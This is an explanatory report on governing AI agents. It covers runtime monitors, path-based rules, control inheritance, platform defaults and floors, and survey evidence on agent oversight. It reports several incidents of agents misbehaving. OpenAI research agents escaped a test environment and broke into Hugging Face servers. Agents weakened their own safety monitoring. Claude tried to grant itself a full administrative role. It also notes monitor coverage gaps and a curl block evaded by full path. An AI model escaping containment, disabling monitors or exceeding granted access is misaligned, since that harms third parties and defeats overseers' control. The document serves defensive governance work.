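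OpenAI's monitor raised alerts after the agent had acted, whereas Claude Code's check blocks actions before they happen. A 30-minute response limits damage that builds up over time, as in the March 2026 incident Srikumar and Nguyen describe, in which an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive data for two hours. It doesn't help when the damage is immediate, such as when an agent emails the wrong person.

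A coverage figure also depends on which activity it counts. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's research models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been taking part in cybersecurity tests, on which OpenAI wasn't running its misbehaviour monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could have monitored all of its coding traffic and still missed the incident.

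OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, and software now does most of the investigating that people would once have done. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run before any human responds. Probes on the model's internal activity pick out suspicious traffic, and a reviewing model reads the agent's recent work. An investigating agent can then go through the agent's full history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

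Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. For a system that already passed on 5.5% of its traffic, this would nearly double the number of cases the model reviews, but it gives the company a way to find out what the probes miss. If the probes missed 0.7 harmful actions a day, as the quick filter does in the example above, a 5% sample would include one about once a month.

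OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings in which people use its leading models. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had strengthened the system because of that incident, so it was likely to do well on the replay. A real case in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later.

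### Harm spread over several steps

The refund agent needs permission to look up orders and to send email. Each permission is harmless by itself. If the agent looks up 5,000 customers and then emails the list to an outside address, no single action breaks a rule about which tools it may use. Similarly, a cap of £100 per refund won't stop a faulty agent from refunding the same £40 kettle fifty times.

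Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should therefore apply to an agent's whole path, meaning the steps it has taken so far plus the one it proposes. In their scheme, each rule gives a proposed action a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. The score can depend on which agent is acting, its earlier steps, the details of the action, and a shared record of what other agents have done. If the scores are π₁ to πₘ, the probability that the action breaks at least one rule is

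v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₘ)

An ordinary permission list is a special case in which the score depends only on the agent and the type of action, and is always 0 or 1. A rule against leaks might instead base the score for any outgoing message on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If that data was level 3 on a scale of 4, an email to someone outside the company would score 0.75.

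Even when an agent takes thousands of steps, most rules for checking its path need only a short running summary, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval. The software updates this summary after each action, so checking the thousandth step takes about as much computation as checking the tenth.

Rules that cover several agents are harder to scale. A bank, for example, may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about a pending deal. If an advisory agent that has read the deal documents hands a task to a trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while the two together break the rule. To catch this, every agent's checks have to consult the same up-to-date record. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the record in their example system can lag when many agents work at once, and that the checks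 may then miss a violation.

Large sets of rules also tend to produce false alarms. If 100 rules each give an action a score of 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of a violation, and the system would probably stop the action even though no single rule scored it highly. The formula treats the rules as independent, but in practice several rules would often flag the same email for the same reason, so the combined score would be too high.

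Knowing the path isn't always enough either. Every time the refund agent does its job properly, it reads a customer's address and then emails someone outside the company. A rule based only on that sequence would flag every refund, so it also has to check that the recipient is that customer. The more such exceptions a company writes, the more it has to rebuild its rules for each new task.

Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments. Their scores are estimates of seriousness that nobody has yet compared with real violation rates. Two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose product they use as their example. The argument that single-action rules miss harmful sequences doesn't depend on any of this, but there is no evidence yet on how many more violations their approach would catch or how many more false alarms it would raise.

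A language model can also take the path into account. Claude Code's check reads the agent's earlier commands along with the proposed one, so it can detect a suspicious combination that no rule covers. Kaptein and colleagues prefer fixed rules because an auditor can rerun them and get the same decision, which a language model doesn't guarantee. A company can use both, with fixed rules for the violations it can define in advance and a model for the rest.

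### Checking the checker

Anthropic and OpenAI have made opposite choices about what the checking model should see. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the verdict. Including the agent's messages and the results of its commands also made the check less accurate in tests. But withholding them leaves the check with less information. If an agent cancels a computing job, for instance, the check can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI's monitors do read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary, since an agent's actions can reveal harmful behavior even when its reasoning doesn't.

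A company also has to choose which model does the checking. A strong model understands more of what an agent is doing, but if it is the same model as the agent, the two may share blind spots. OpenAI mainly uses its strongest models and adds older ones as a second opinion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes research from 2023 that combined weaker trusted models, stronger untrusted ones and limited human attention. The combination worked better than any one of them alone.

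A check that works today may work less well with the next model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

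A company therefore has to measure its check's miss rate again whenever the agent's model changes. As with audits, the work doesn't grow with volume. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,350 harmful cases, but realistic cases are hard to get. Anthropic had only 52, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. Artificial cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but the check missed only 5.7% of those, a third of its miss rate on the real ones.

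## What it means for a new deployment to inherit controls

A new deployment inherits controls when it receives them from a layer above it, such as the company or the platform, without its builder having to add them. A company that has spent months tuning a check for one agent will want the next agent to inherit that check so that nobody has to rebuild it.

The term *control inheritance* comes from US federal computer security. In the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system inherits a control when people other than those responsible for the system develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor that control. Those people may work for the same organisation or a different one. In NIST's terms, a *common control* is one that several systems inherit, such as the guards at a shared data centre. A system-specific control protects one system, and that system's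 own team provides it. NIST's *hybrid control* is part common and part system-specific. For example, a company's payment system might enforce a refund cap on every agent, while each department chooses the amount.

This definition requires someone to assess and monitor a control on the agents' behalf, as well as switch it on. If a company turns on a filter for all its agents and nobody ever checks it again, the filter doesn't meet the definition.

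Companies can reuse earlier safety work in other ways that look similar but give a new agent less protection:

| What the new agent gets | What its builder has to do | What happens when the company later fixes a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An inherited control | Register the agent | The fix reaches the agent |
| A copy of a template | Copy the settings | The copy keeps the flaw until someone edits it |
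| A certificate from an earlier agent | Show that the two agents are alike | Nothing, because a certificate is only evidence about the earlier agent |
| A written policy | Build a control that satisfies it | The builder has to change the control |

Suppose 40 teams copy a refund cap from the same template, and the company discovers that the cap ignores refunds in foreign currencies. If each team has a 95% chance of correcting its copy within a week, about two agents will still have the flaw after that week, and the chance that all 40 teams finish in time is 13%. If the agents inherit the cap instead, one correction reaches all 40, but a bad change would reach them just as quickly.

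### What can pass down

Every deployment of a model starts with the behaviour that the model's developer trained into it. The deployer gets this without doing anything, but may lose some of it by switching models. In Claude Code, the model a company chooses is only a default, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*. The company's own developers can pick a different one for a session unless the company also restricts the list of available models. Trained behaviour fits NIST's definition imperfectly, because the model's developer sees too little of each deployment to monitor whether the behaviour persists there.

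New deployments can also inherit platform checks. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, though users who had already set a different default kept it. A company's administrators can choose a default for everyone or turn the check off, and Garner Health made the check the default for all 550 of its employees.

An organisation can add its own rules, such as a ban on agents reading certain folders or contacting certain websites. These rules apply only to the organisation's own agents. If a shop's refund agent settles a claim with a courier's agent, the courier's agent inherits the courier's rules, not the shop's.

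Human responsibilities are the hardest controls to pass down to a new deployment. Microsoft requires every agent to have a *sponsor* from creation, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the business still needs it. An *owner*, who looks after the technical side, is optional. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes its sponsor. When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's software passes the role to that person's manager.

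These rules ensure that every agent has a named sponsor, but not that the sponsor has time to oversee it. If two employees who each sponsor 15 agents leave, their manager becomes responsible for 30 agents, possibly without having heard of any of them. The software can fill in a sponsor automatically, but the company still has to check that the sponsor knows what the agent does and has time to oversee it.

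### Defaults and floors in four products

Companies can already buy controls that a new deployment inherits either as a *default*, which applies unless someone changes it, or as a *floor*, which applies whether or not the deployer wants it. The deployer can usually set stricter controls than the floor.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through Bedrock, where a company can set up a guardrail, a set of filters for things like personal data and banned topics. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how the company can apply a guardrail to every model call in all its accounts. Google Cloud's similar product, Model Armor, screens prompts and responses using templates written for each project. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes how a company sets minimum requirements for those templates.

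Microsoft's product controls agents through identities rather than text. Each agent gets an identity, much like an employee's login, and each identity comes from a *blueprint*. Administrators can attach access policies to a blueprint, and those policies apply to every agent created from it. In Claude Code, managed settings apply a company's permission rules on its developers' machines.

| Product | Who can weaken what passes down | When a later change reaches existing agents |
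| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's guardrails | Central administrators only | At the next model call, once an administrator has updated the policy |
| Google's floor settings | Anyone with permission to change the project's settings | Within minutes where Google screens traffic directly; otherwise when someone next edits the template |
| Microsoft's blueprints | Administrators, who can also give a single agent extra permissions | When the agent next requests access |
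| Claude Code's managed settings | Company administrators; developers can add permissions unless the company locks the list | Usually within an hour, though some changes wait for a restart or the developer's consent |

Google's floor settings are defaults rather than minimums, because a project can inherit, replace or disable them. Replacing them can remove a protection by accident. In Google's example, a folder of projects requires a filter for malicious links, and one project sets its own requirement to detect prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model with planted instructions). Templates in that project then need only the injection filter, so a team that probably meant to add a protection has also dropped one. A company can get closer to a true minimum by not letting project teams change these settings.

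With the same two rules, Amazon would apply both filters. It combines the guardrails set by the company, the account and the application, and where they overlap, the strictest one applies. Departments can't edit the company's guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, any account placed under a protected part of the organisation automatically inherits that part's safeguards.

Even this minimum protection has gaps. A company needs a separate guardrail for each Amazon region where it wants enforcement. Administrators can also exclude particular models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Another setting lets applications mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check. AWS advises setting this to "ignore" so that departments can't use the marks to get around the filter, but the sample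 policy just below that advice sets it to "honor", so an administrator who copied the sample would still let departments do this.

Inherited checks cost more as agents multiply. AWS charges for each guardrail and counts the checks towards the usage limits of the account that makes the call. A department that adds ten busy agents therefore has to budget for the company's filters as well as its own, and make sure its usage limits are high enough.

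Later changes to a control don't always reach existing agents. Amazon's policy names one fixed version of a guardrail, so an improved version has no effect until an administrator updates the policy. Google checks a template only when someone creates or edits it, so a weak template from before the minimum was set can stay in use. Google Cloud's more expensive security plans do flag such templates for someone to fix.

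A new machine can run Claude Code without some or all of the company's rules if it can't reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that a disconnected machine normally uses its last saved copy of the rules. A machine that has never fetched them has no copy, so by default it runs with only the rules installed on the machine itself, if there are any. Companies can close this gap by having Claude Code refuse to start until it has fetched the rules, but then nobody can start work when the connection fails.

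A rule can also apply to every agent and still fail to block the action it was meant to stop. For example, a Claude Code rule that forbids curl, a common program for transferring data, blocks the command as Claude usually writes it, but not when the program is called by its full file path. Anthropic recommends restricting network access instead, which works however the agent writes the command.

### The forty-first agent

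An online homeware shop runs 40 agents that answer questions, track deliveries and write product descriptions. None of them can move money. The customer service department wants a forty-first agent that can issue refunds. The company has set up its controls so that new agents inherit them, and the department registers the agent properly.

| Area | What the agent receives automatically | What someone has to decide afresh |
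| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | A filter that stops card numbers from leaving the company | Which customer details a refund email may contain |
| Access | A block on signing in after suspicious behaviour | Which orders and accounts the agent can reach |
| Spending | Nothing, because no earlier agent could spend | A limit per refund and per day |
| Approval | A company rule that a person must approve payments above £200 | Who approves, and who covers nights and holidays |
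| Logs | A record of each sign-in | What to record about each refund |
| Responsibility | A sponsor, by default the person who created the agent | Whether that person is suitable, who the technical owner is, and whom to call in an incident |

The company can't set the daily spending limit in advance because the right amount depends on the department's business. Suppose the agent normally handles 300 refunds a day, averaging £40, or £12,000 in total. With only the £200 approval rule, a faulty agent that paid £200 every time could lose the company £60,000 in a day without needing approval. A daily limit of £15,000 would stop it after 75 refunds and rarely interfere with ordinary business. In NIST's terms this is a hybrid control, since the department picks the figure and the company's payment system enforces it.

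The department also needs to decide what to log, because a sign-in record shows that the agent reached the payment system but not why it paid. To judge a refund afterwards, a reviewer would need the order number, the amount, the customer's evidence and the name of anyone who approved it. If the department decides this only after something goes wrong, it won't have those records for the first bad refunds.

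Departments will sometimes want a different rule from the company's. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every refund above £200, but customer service wants approval for every refund above £100. If the strictest rule applies, the threshold is £100. With 30 refunds a day above £100, six of them above £200, the approver handles 30 requests a day instead of six. At three minutes each, that takes an hour and a half instead of 18 minutes, but the department has chosen to take on the extra work.

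If the department instead wants a £500 threshold and the company's rule is a default, the £500 threshold takes effect and the company may never find out. If the rule is a floor, the threshold stays at £200 unless the company grants an exception.

Sometimes neither rule is stricter overall. The company may require departments to keep the evidence for every payment for two years, while customer service has promised to delete customers' photographs after 30 days. A photograph of a broken lamp is the evidence for the refund, so the department can't follow both rules. Software that picks the strictest rule can't resolve this conflict, because one rule is stricter about accountability and the other about privacy. Somebody with authority over both rules has to decide, preferably before the agent starts work.

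### Agents outside the registry

All of this assumes the department registered the agent. If an employee had built it as an ordinary script that used a shared password, the company's access policies wouldn't have treated it as an agent, and it would have had no sponsor. For inheritance to do much good, a company therefore needs an inventory of its agents, an identity for each one so that software can apply the right rules, and a person who will retire each agent when its work ends.

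In the earlier example, 1.5 of a company's ten harmful actions a day got past its control. If unregistered agents carry out a tenth of the work and the control doesn't cover them, 2.4 harmful actions a day get through. The number would be higher if people tend to leave their riskier experiments unregistered.

Finding every agent is difficult because, as Microsoft notes, agents can enter an organisation through several channels, each with its own points for monitoring and control. A company's managed settings for Claude Code apply only to that tool, so a developer can also move in and out of coverage during a day by switching between Claude Code and another tool that uses the same model.

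Strict rules can make a company's registry of agents less complete. Microsoft warns that blocking all agent identities can push teams towards "less transparent" identities, such as those meant for ordinary applications. The agents then keep working, but the company sees less of what they do. To keep its registry complete, a company has to make registering an agent easier than avoiding registration.

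Retiring an agent works best when no one has to remember to do it. Microsoft lets a company grant an agent access for a limited period and notifies the sponsor before the period ends. An extension needs a new approval, and if the sponsor does nothing, the access expires.

### When power passes down without the safeguards

Agents can inherit permissions in the same way as controls. With Microsoft's blueprints, an administrator can approve a permission once for every present and future agent from that blueprint, if the blueprint's developer has marked the system the permission applies to as inheritable. Microsoft offers this so that administrators don't have to approve the same permission for each agent.

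Suppose the homeware shop creates its refund agent from the blueprint it used for the other 40, and an administrator grants the refund permission to that blueprint. If the payment system is on the inheritable list, all 41 agents can issue refunds, although the department set a spending limit for only one of them. The mistake would be hard to spot, because Microsoft's administration pages don't show inherited permissions on individual agents. Those permissions appear only in the temporary credentials an agent receives while running.

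The shop could avoid this by giving the refund agent its own blueprint, which administrators could also disable in an emergency without stopping the other 40 agents. Alternatively, the shop could keep the permission off the inheritable list. One of Microsoft's examples does this for an agent with powerful permissions, so that each installation needs a new decision.

Microsoft recommends regularly auditing inherited permissions and removing unused ones, but this is harder than it sounds. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes four places in Microsoft's system where an agent's permissions to use other software may be declared, inherited or assigned. Microsoft blocks some of the riskier permissions for agents, but Compass Security found no restriction in its tests on giving an agent powerful roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These roles include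 Owner, which gives full control over the resources it covers.

An agent may also take on the access of the person it works for. Suppose a finance manager who can read the payroll and approve payments of up to £50,000 asks an agent to sort invoices. If the agent signs in as the manager, it can do both of those things too. The company set the £50,000 limit for a person who makes perhaps ten payments a day and has to answer for each of them. Ten wrong payments at that limit would lose £500,000, while an agent making 1,000 a day could lose £50 million.

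Agents can also grant too much access. In a case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it.

The problem grows when agents start other agents. The shop's refund agent might start ten helpers to clear a backlog and pass its payment access to each. If every helper gets its own daily limit of £15,000, together they can pay out £150,000 a day. If the helpers have no identities of their own, all their refunds will appear in the logs under one agent, and nobody can stop a faulty helper without stopping the rest. The helpers should have separate identities but share the original £15,000 daily limit.

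When Claude Code can't read the list of forbidden actions in a company's settings, it also ignores the list of permitted actions beside it, so the permissions never take effect without their restrictions. The shop's payment system could similarly reject any agent that has permission to issue refunds but no spending limit.

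## The case for inheriting controls by default

The homeware shop's refund agent received some of its controls automatically, and the department had to choose the others. Several governments would like agents to start with more protection already in place. The argument for this has four premises:

1. When deployers choose controls themselves, many leave out ones that their agents need.
2. People mostly keep the settings they start with.
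3. A control that protected earlier deployments also protects a new one.
4. Applying the same rules everywhere costs less than the gaps that would otherwise appear.

If all four premises hold, a new deployment should start with its controls switched on, and anyone who wants to remove one should have to give a reason. The third depends on how controls perform in unfamiliar work, which the next section examines. A later section covers the objection that a flaw in a shared control can affect every customer at once.

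### Official support for the idea

The idea comes from computer security, where people call it "secure by default". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described it in guidance written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. They define secure-by-default products as "secure to use 'out of the box' with little to no configuration changes necessary". The security features should also cost nothing extra. Customers often configure products wrongly or install fixes too late, so CISA and its partners want manufacturers to take over much of that work.

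Customers can still change the settings. According to the 2023 version that National Law Review summarised, they should know that doing so can expose them to risk. The edition on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a section on "hardening" and "loosening" guides. A hardening guide lists what a customer must do to make a product safe. A loosening guide starts from a safe product and lists the changes that would weaken it, so the customer has to consider which protections to remove instead of which to add.

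In May 2026, six agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) says, "Safe and secure defaults reduce deployment risk and support system security". The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and to keep detailed logs by default. They also want companies to deny access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry.

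Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closest to recommending that agents inherit controls by default. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents get "least privilege by default, with explicit escalation paths for elevated permissions", so an agent starts with little access and somebody has to ask for more. IMDA also observes that safeguards written into prompts tend to vary between users, while a company can define system-level safeguards once and enforce them consistently.

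None of these organisations argues for all four premises. CISA and its partners were writing for software manufacturers, not for companies that build agents on another company's platform. The six agencies call for guardrails that agents can't override, which leaves open whether a deployer may override them. IMDA wants security teams to write templates that technical teams "implement or adapt", but a team that adapts its own copy won't receive later fixes. All of this is advice, not a statement of what the law requires.

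### Do deployers leave controls out?

Surveys suggest that many companies are poorly prepared to govern their agents. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* reports that Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people in August and September 2025. Deloitte found that 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately and 74% planned to within two years. Only 21% of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing agents.

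*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* reports results from McKinsey and the software company R Systems. SAP publishes one finding from its own LeanIX division and another from Gartner.

| Who asked | Respondents | Main result | Commercial interest |
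| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 3,235 people | 21% report mature governance of agents | Sells advice on AI |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | 87% say their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | Runs surveys for clients; sponsor not named |
| SAP LeanIX | Number not given | Fewer than half can see an inventory of their agents | Sells an agent registry |
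| R Systems and Everest Group | 206 organisations | 7% have policies specific to agents | R Systems builds AI systems for clients |
| McKinsey | Nearly 500 organisations | One-third are taking steps on responsible AI practices, including controls for agents | Sells advice on AI |
| Gartner | Number not given | 13% believe they have the right governance for agents | Sells research and advice |

Most of these firms sell something that would help with the problem they found, which probably affects the questions they ask and the answers they publicise. A firm that sells agent registries, for example, has little reason to report that companies already have them. But respondents gain little by making their own employer look careless, so a manager who admits that the company has no inventory of its agents is fairly believable, even in a vendor's survey.

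The larger problem is that the questions don't test the premise directly, since no result in the table concerns a particular control on a particular agent. A company with no written policy on agents might run all of them on a platform that filters private data automatically. The 87% is hard to interpret because even a company with excellent controls might agree that it needs better ones. The Vanson Bourne questions also covered five kinds of AI, including chatbots and predictive analytics, so many of the answers may not be about agents.

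"Mature" is also a matter of opinion, and Deloitte's result is more than a year old and predates the release of Microsoft's agent registry. R Systems' published summary reports that 7% had specific policies and 30% had only a generic AI framework or nothing, but it doesn't account for the other 63%.

SAP's inventory question is the most useful because respondents can check their answer, and because inheriting controls depends on a company knowing which agents it has.

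In Vanson Bourne's survey, 46% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no matching figures for companies that moved slowly, so speed may not be the cause.

Data on what people do with their settings are more convincing. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a permission prompt. (A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer.) 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

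If both percentages refer to all active users, about 97% of users who wrote a rule wrote one that makes the prompts almost useless. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

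Some of those sessions probably ran on isolated test machines, where skipping the checks is reasonable. A small number of heavy users could also account for many of them. And individual developers made most of these choices, not companies deploying agents for customers. Even so, the numbers are large, and these developers understand software better than most deployers do. Many people will probably go without a control if it interrupts them often enough.

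### Do people keep what they start with?

The Claude Code figures support the first premise but count against the second. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default on every plan, and about half of command-line users had weakened that default. If people always kept their defaults, Anthropic would have found almost no rules.

Evidence from other kinds of software is more encouraging. In 2021, Google enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone. Google's *Safer Internet Day 2022* (2022) credits this with a 50% decrease in compromised accounts.

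It isn't clear what Google compared. TechTarget quotes Google as reporting a decrease "among those users", which suggests it compared the same accounts before and after enrollment. 9to5Google quotes it as "compared to those not enrolled", which suggests it compared two groups. A comparison between groups would be less reliable because, as Neowin reported, Google automatically enrolled only "correctly configured" accounts. People who have set up a recovery phone number are probably more careful with their passwords too, so they might have had fewer break-ins anyway. Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts, according to Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half*, so outsiders can't tell which comparison it made.

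The 50% also reflects both the share of people who kept the extra step and how well it worked for them. Compromises would fall by 50% if everyone kept it and it stopped half of break-ins, or if only 80% kept it and it stopped 62.5% of break-ins for those people. The second premise depends on the share who kept it, which the published result doesn't include. The total also includes more than two million YouTube creators for whom Google made the step mandatory. They are only about 1% of the total, but they can't show whether people keep defaults because they had no choice.

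Microsoft has published a similar comparison. In 2019 it began turning on a bundle of sign-in protections, called security defaults, for new business customers. In 2022 it reported that organisations with these defaults suffered 80% less compromise than its customers overall, and that most customers left them on. This is closer to a company deploying agents, because an administrator decides for everybody. But the defaults may not explain the whole gap, because newer customers differ from older ones in other ways. For example, they are less likely to have old software that can't use modern sign-in methods, and attackers may find them less interesting than a large bank.

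Amazon made a related change in 2023, when it started blocking public access by default on new storage buckets, which hold customers' files on its cloud service. Companies had often exposed private data by leaving a bucket open. The new default did not close existing buckets, so a company with ten years of files would have benefited much less than one that had just signed up. Comparing leaks from buckets created just before and just after the change would be a cleaner test than Google's or Microsoft's, because the two groups of customers should be similar.

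These cases make it likely that people keep a protective default when it rarely gets in their way. Two-step verification interrupts someone occasionally, usually on a new device, and a closed storage bucket interrupts nobody who wants to keep files private. But a permission prompt can interrupt a developer dozens of times a day. The second premise is reasonable for filters and access limits that work in the background, but weak for controls that repeatedly stop work until someone responds.

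### Anthropic changes the default

In response to the permission data, Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that the automated check would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Some people who had chosen a different default saw a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the computing the check requires, which fits CISA's view that customers shouldn't pay extra for security.

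Enterprise customers had to wait, as did companies that use Claude through Anthropic's API or through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, which it planned to make "in the coming month". On 22 October, it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans starting the following week. More than two months after the first announcement, the default had still not changed for Enterprise customers, whose administrators would get an email before it did.

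There are good reasons to go slowly with large organisations. An administrator may have built an approval process around the old prompts, and an unexpected change could break it or violate a promise to an auditor. But this means a company with thousands of developers can be among the last to receive a protective default. Until it does, its administrators have to turn on the check themselves, and if the first premise is right, many of them won't do so.

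Anthropic could also use the uneven schedule to test the second premise. It could measure how the share of sessions that start with all checks bypassed changed on Team plans after 14 August, and compare that with the change on Enterprise plans over the same weeks. If the share fell much further on Team plans, the new default would be a likely reason. He and colleagues used the same method to estimate how much AI raised developers' output. The result would be better evidence than the sign-in figures because it concerns agents and directly measures whether people keep the control.

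The change also raises a doubt about who should set defaults. Anthropic replaced a prompt that few people used well with software that catches far more, and its evidence for doing so is fairly strong. But it also benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping, and it told customers that the new default would increase output. A deployer who inherits a platform's default accepts the platform's judgement about how much safety to trade for speed. This default seems to improve both, but safety and speed won't always be compatible, and a deployer who never looks at the setting won't notice when they conflict.

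### What uniform rules cost

A rule that applies to every agent will sometimes block legitimate work, and some people will get around it. Vanson Bourne asked managers how they used AI in ways their employer might not know about. One at a healthcare company in Canada admitted to uploading business and company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, because "blocking access doesn't work". SAP quotes Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, as saying that employees who can't do their work with approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones, which carry much greater risks.

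Gusto, the payroll company, found that permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely, and adopted the automated check partly for that reason. If a quarter of a company's actions bypassed all checks, a control that catches 89% of the harmful actions it examines would stop at most 67% of all harmful actions. A control that caught only 70%, but that nobody minded enough to turn off, would stop slightly more.

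The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on how many people evade the rule. Take a company with 100 agents that is thinking about making a certain control compulsory. If builders can choose, 40 agents go without it. Each of those causes an expected £10,000 of damage a year, while each agent with the control loses £2,000 of useful work to wrongly blocked actions. The annual cost is

(40 × £10,000) + (60 × £2,000) = £520,000

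Now suppose the control is compulsory and a few builders evade it by running their agents outside the company's registry. Those agents lose the company's other controls as well, so each causes £30,000 of damage. If five builders do this, the cost is

(5 × £30,000) + (95 × £2,000) = £340,000

The rule saves £180,000. If ten builders evade it, the cost rises to £480,000 and most of the saving disappears. If twelve do, the cost rises to £536,000, which is more than the company would have spent by letting people choose.

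These amounts are hypothetical, but the pattern should be common, because an agent outside the registry is usually more dangerous than a registered agent that lacks one control. Making the control less annoying would help mainly because fewer builders would want to evade it. The direct savings would matter less. If wrongly blocked work cost £200 per agent instead of £2,000, the company could tolerate only 13 evasions instead of 11 before the rule did more harm than good.

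Nobody seems to know the evasion rate for agents. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents believed people at their company were using unapproved AI tools. But a company where one employee uses a forbidden chatbot counts the same in that figure as one where half of all agents are unregistered.

Letting every builder choose controls also takes staff time, because someone has to work them out for each agent. If that takes 20 hours of the builder's and the security team's time, a company that adds 100 agents a month spends 2,000 hours a month on it, the work of 12 or 13 people. If 90 of those agents use the default controls and ten need an exception, the work takes 200 hours.

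Managers seem to want approval to take less time. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said the approach to approval and control had to become more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. A good default can provide both for ordinary agents, because the agents get the controls without their builders having to negotiate them.

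Some defaults create more work as the number of agents grows. The six agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person whenever it is uncertain. If agents at the company with 500,000 actions a day were uncertain about 1% of them, people would receive 5,000 requests a day, enough to occupy more than 30 full-time reviewers. The agencies accept this kind of inefficiency. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That preference is defensible, but they don't estimate how much risk it would reduce or how much efficiency it would sacrifice, and a company that loses customers to a faster competitor may judge it differently.

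Michael Privat of Availity, a healthcare administration company, objects to companies applying a single approach to everything. He thinks many are stretching rules written for earlier AI to cover agents, even though agents take actions with side effects. "The policy is one generation behind," he told TechTarget. He is mostly criticizing outdated rules, which a company could replace with new ones. But his criticism also points to a weakness of inheritance, which makes it easy to keep applying an old rule to every new agent without checking whether it still makes sense.

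### Few floors and adjustable defaults

Supporters of inheritance can answer the objection about cost by proposing only a few floors and leaving the other controls as defaults. A control makes a good floor when the harm it prevents is severe, legitimate exceptions are rare and it seldom blocks ordinary work. A ban on sending customers' passwords outside the company probably meets these conditions, but a £200 limit on refunds probably doesn't if one department sells £20 lamps and another sells £900 sofas.

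Several companies in IMDA's case studies do something like this. Dayos, an AI automation company in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as broken connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

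A single rule would have served Dayos badly. If engineers had to approve the password resets too, they would be approving 90% of requests instead of 30%. If the agent could act alone on everything, it could change the company's security settings without anyone checking. Dayos also scores types of request instead of negotiating each one, so the work of setting controls needn't grow with the number of requests. However, Dayos doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes, so it's hard to judge whether the company assigned the right controls to each type of request.

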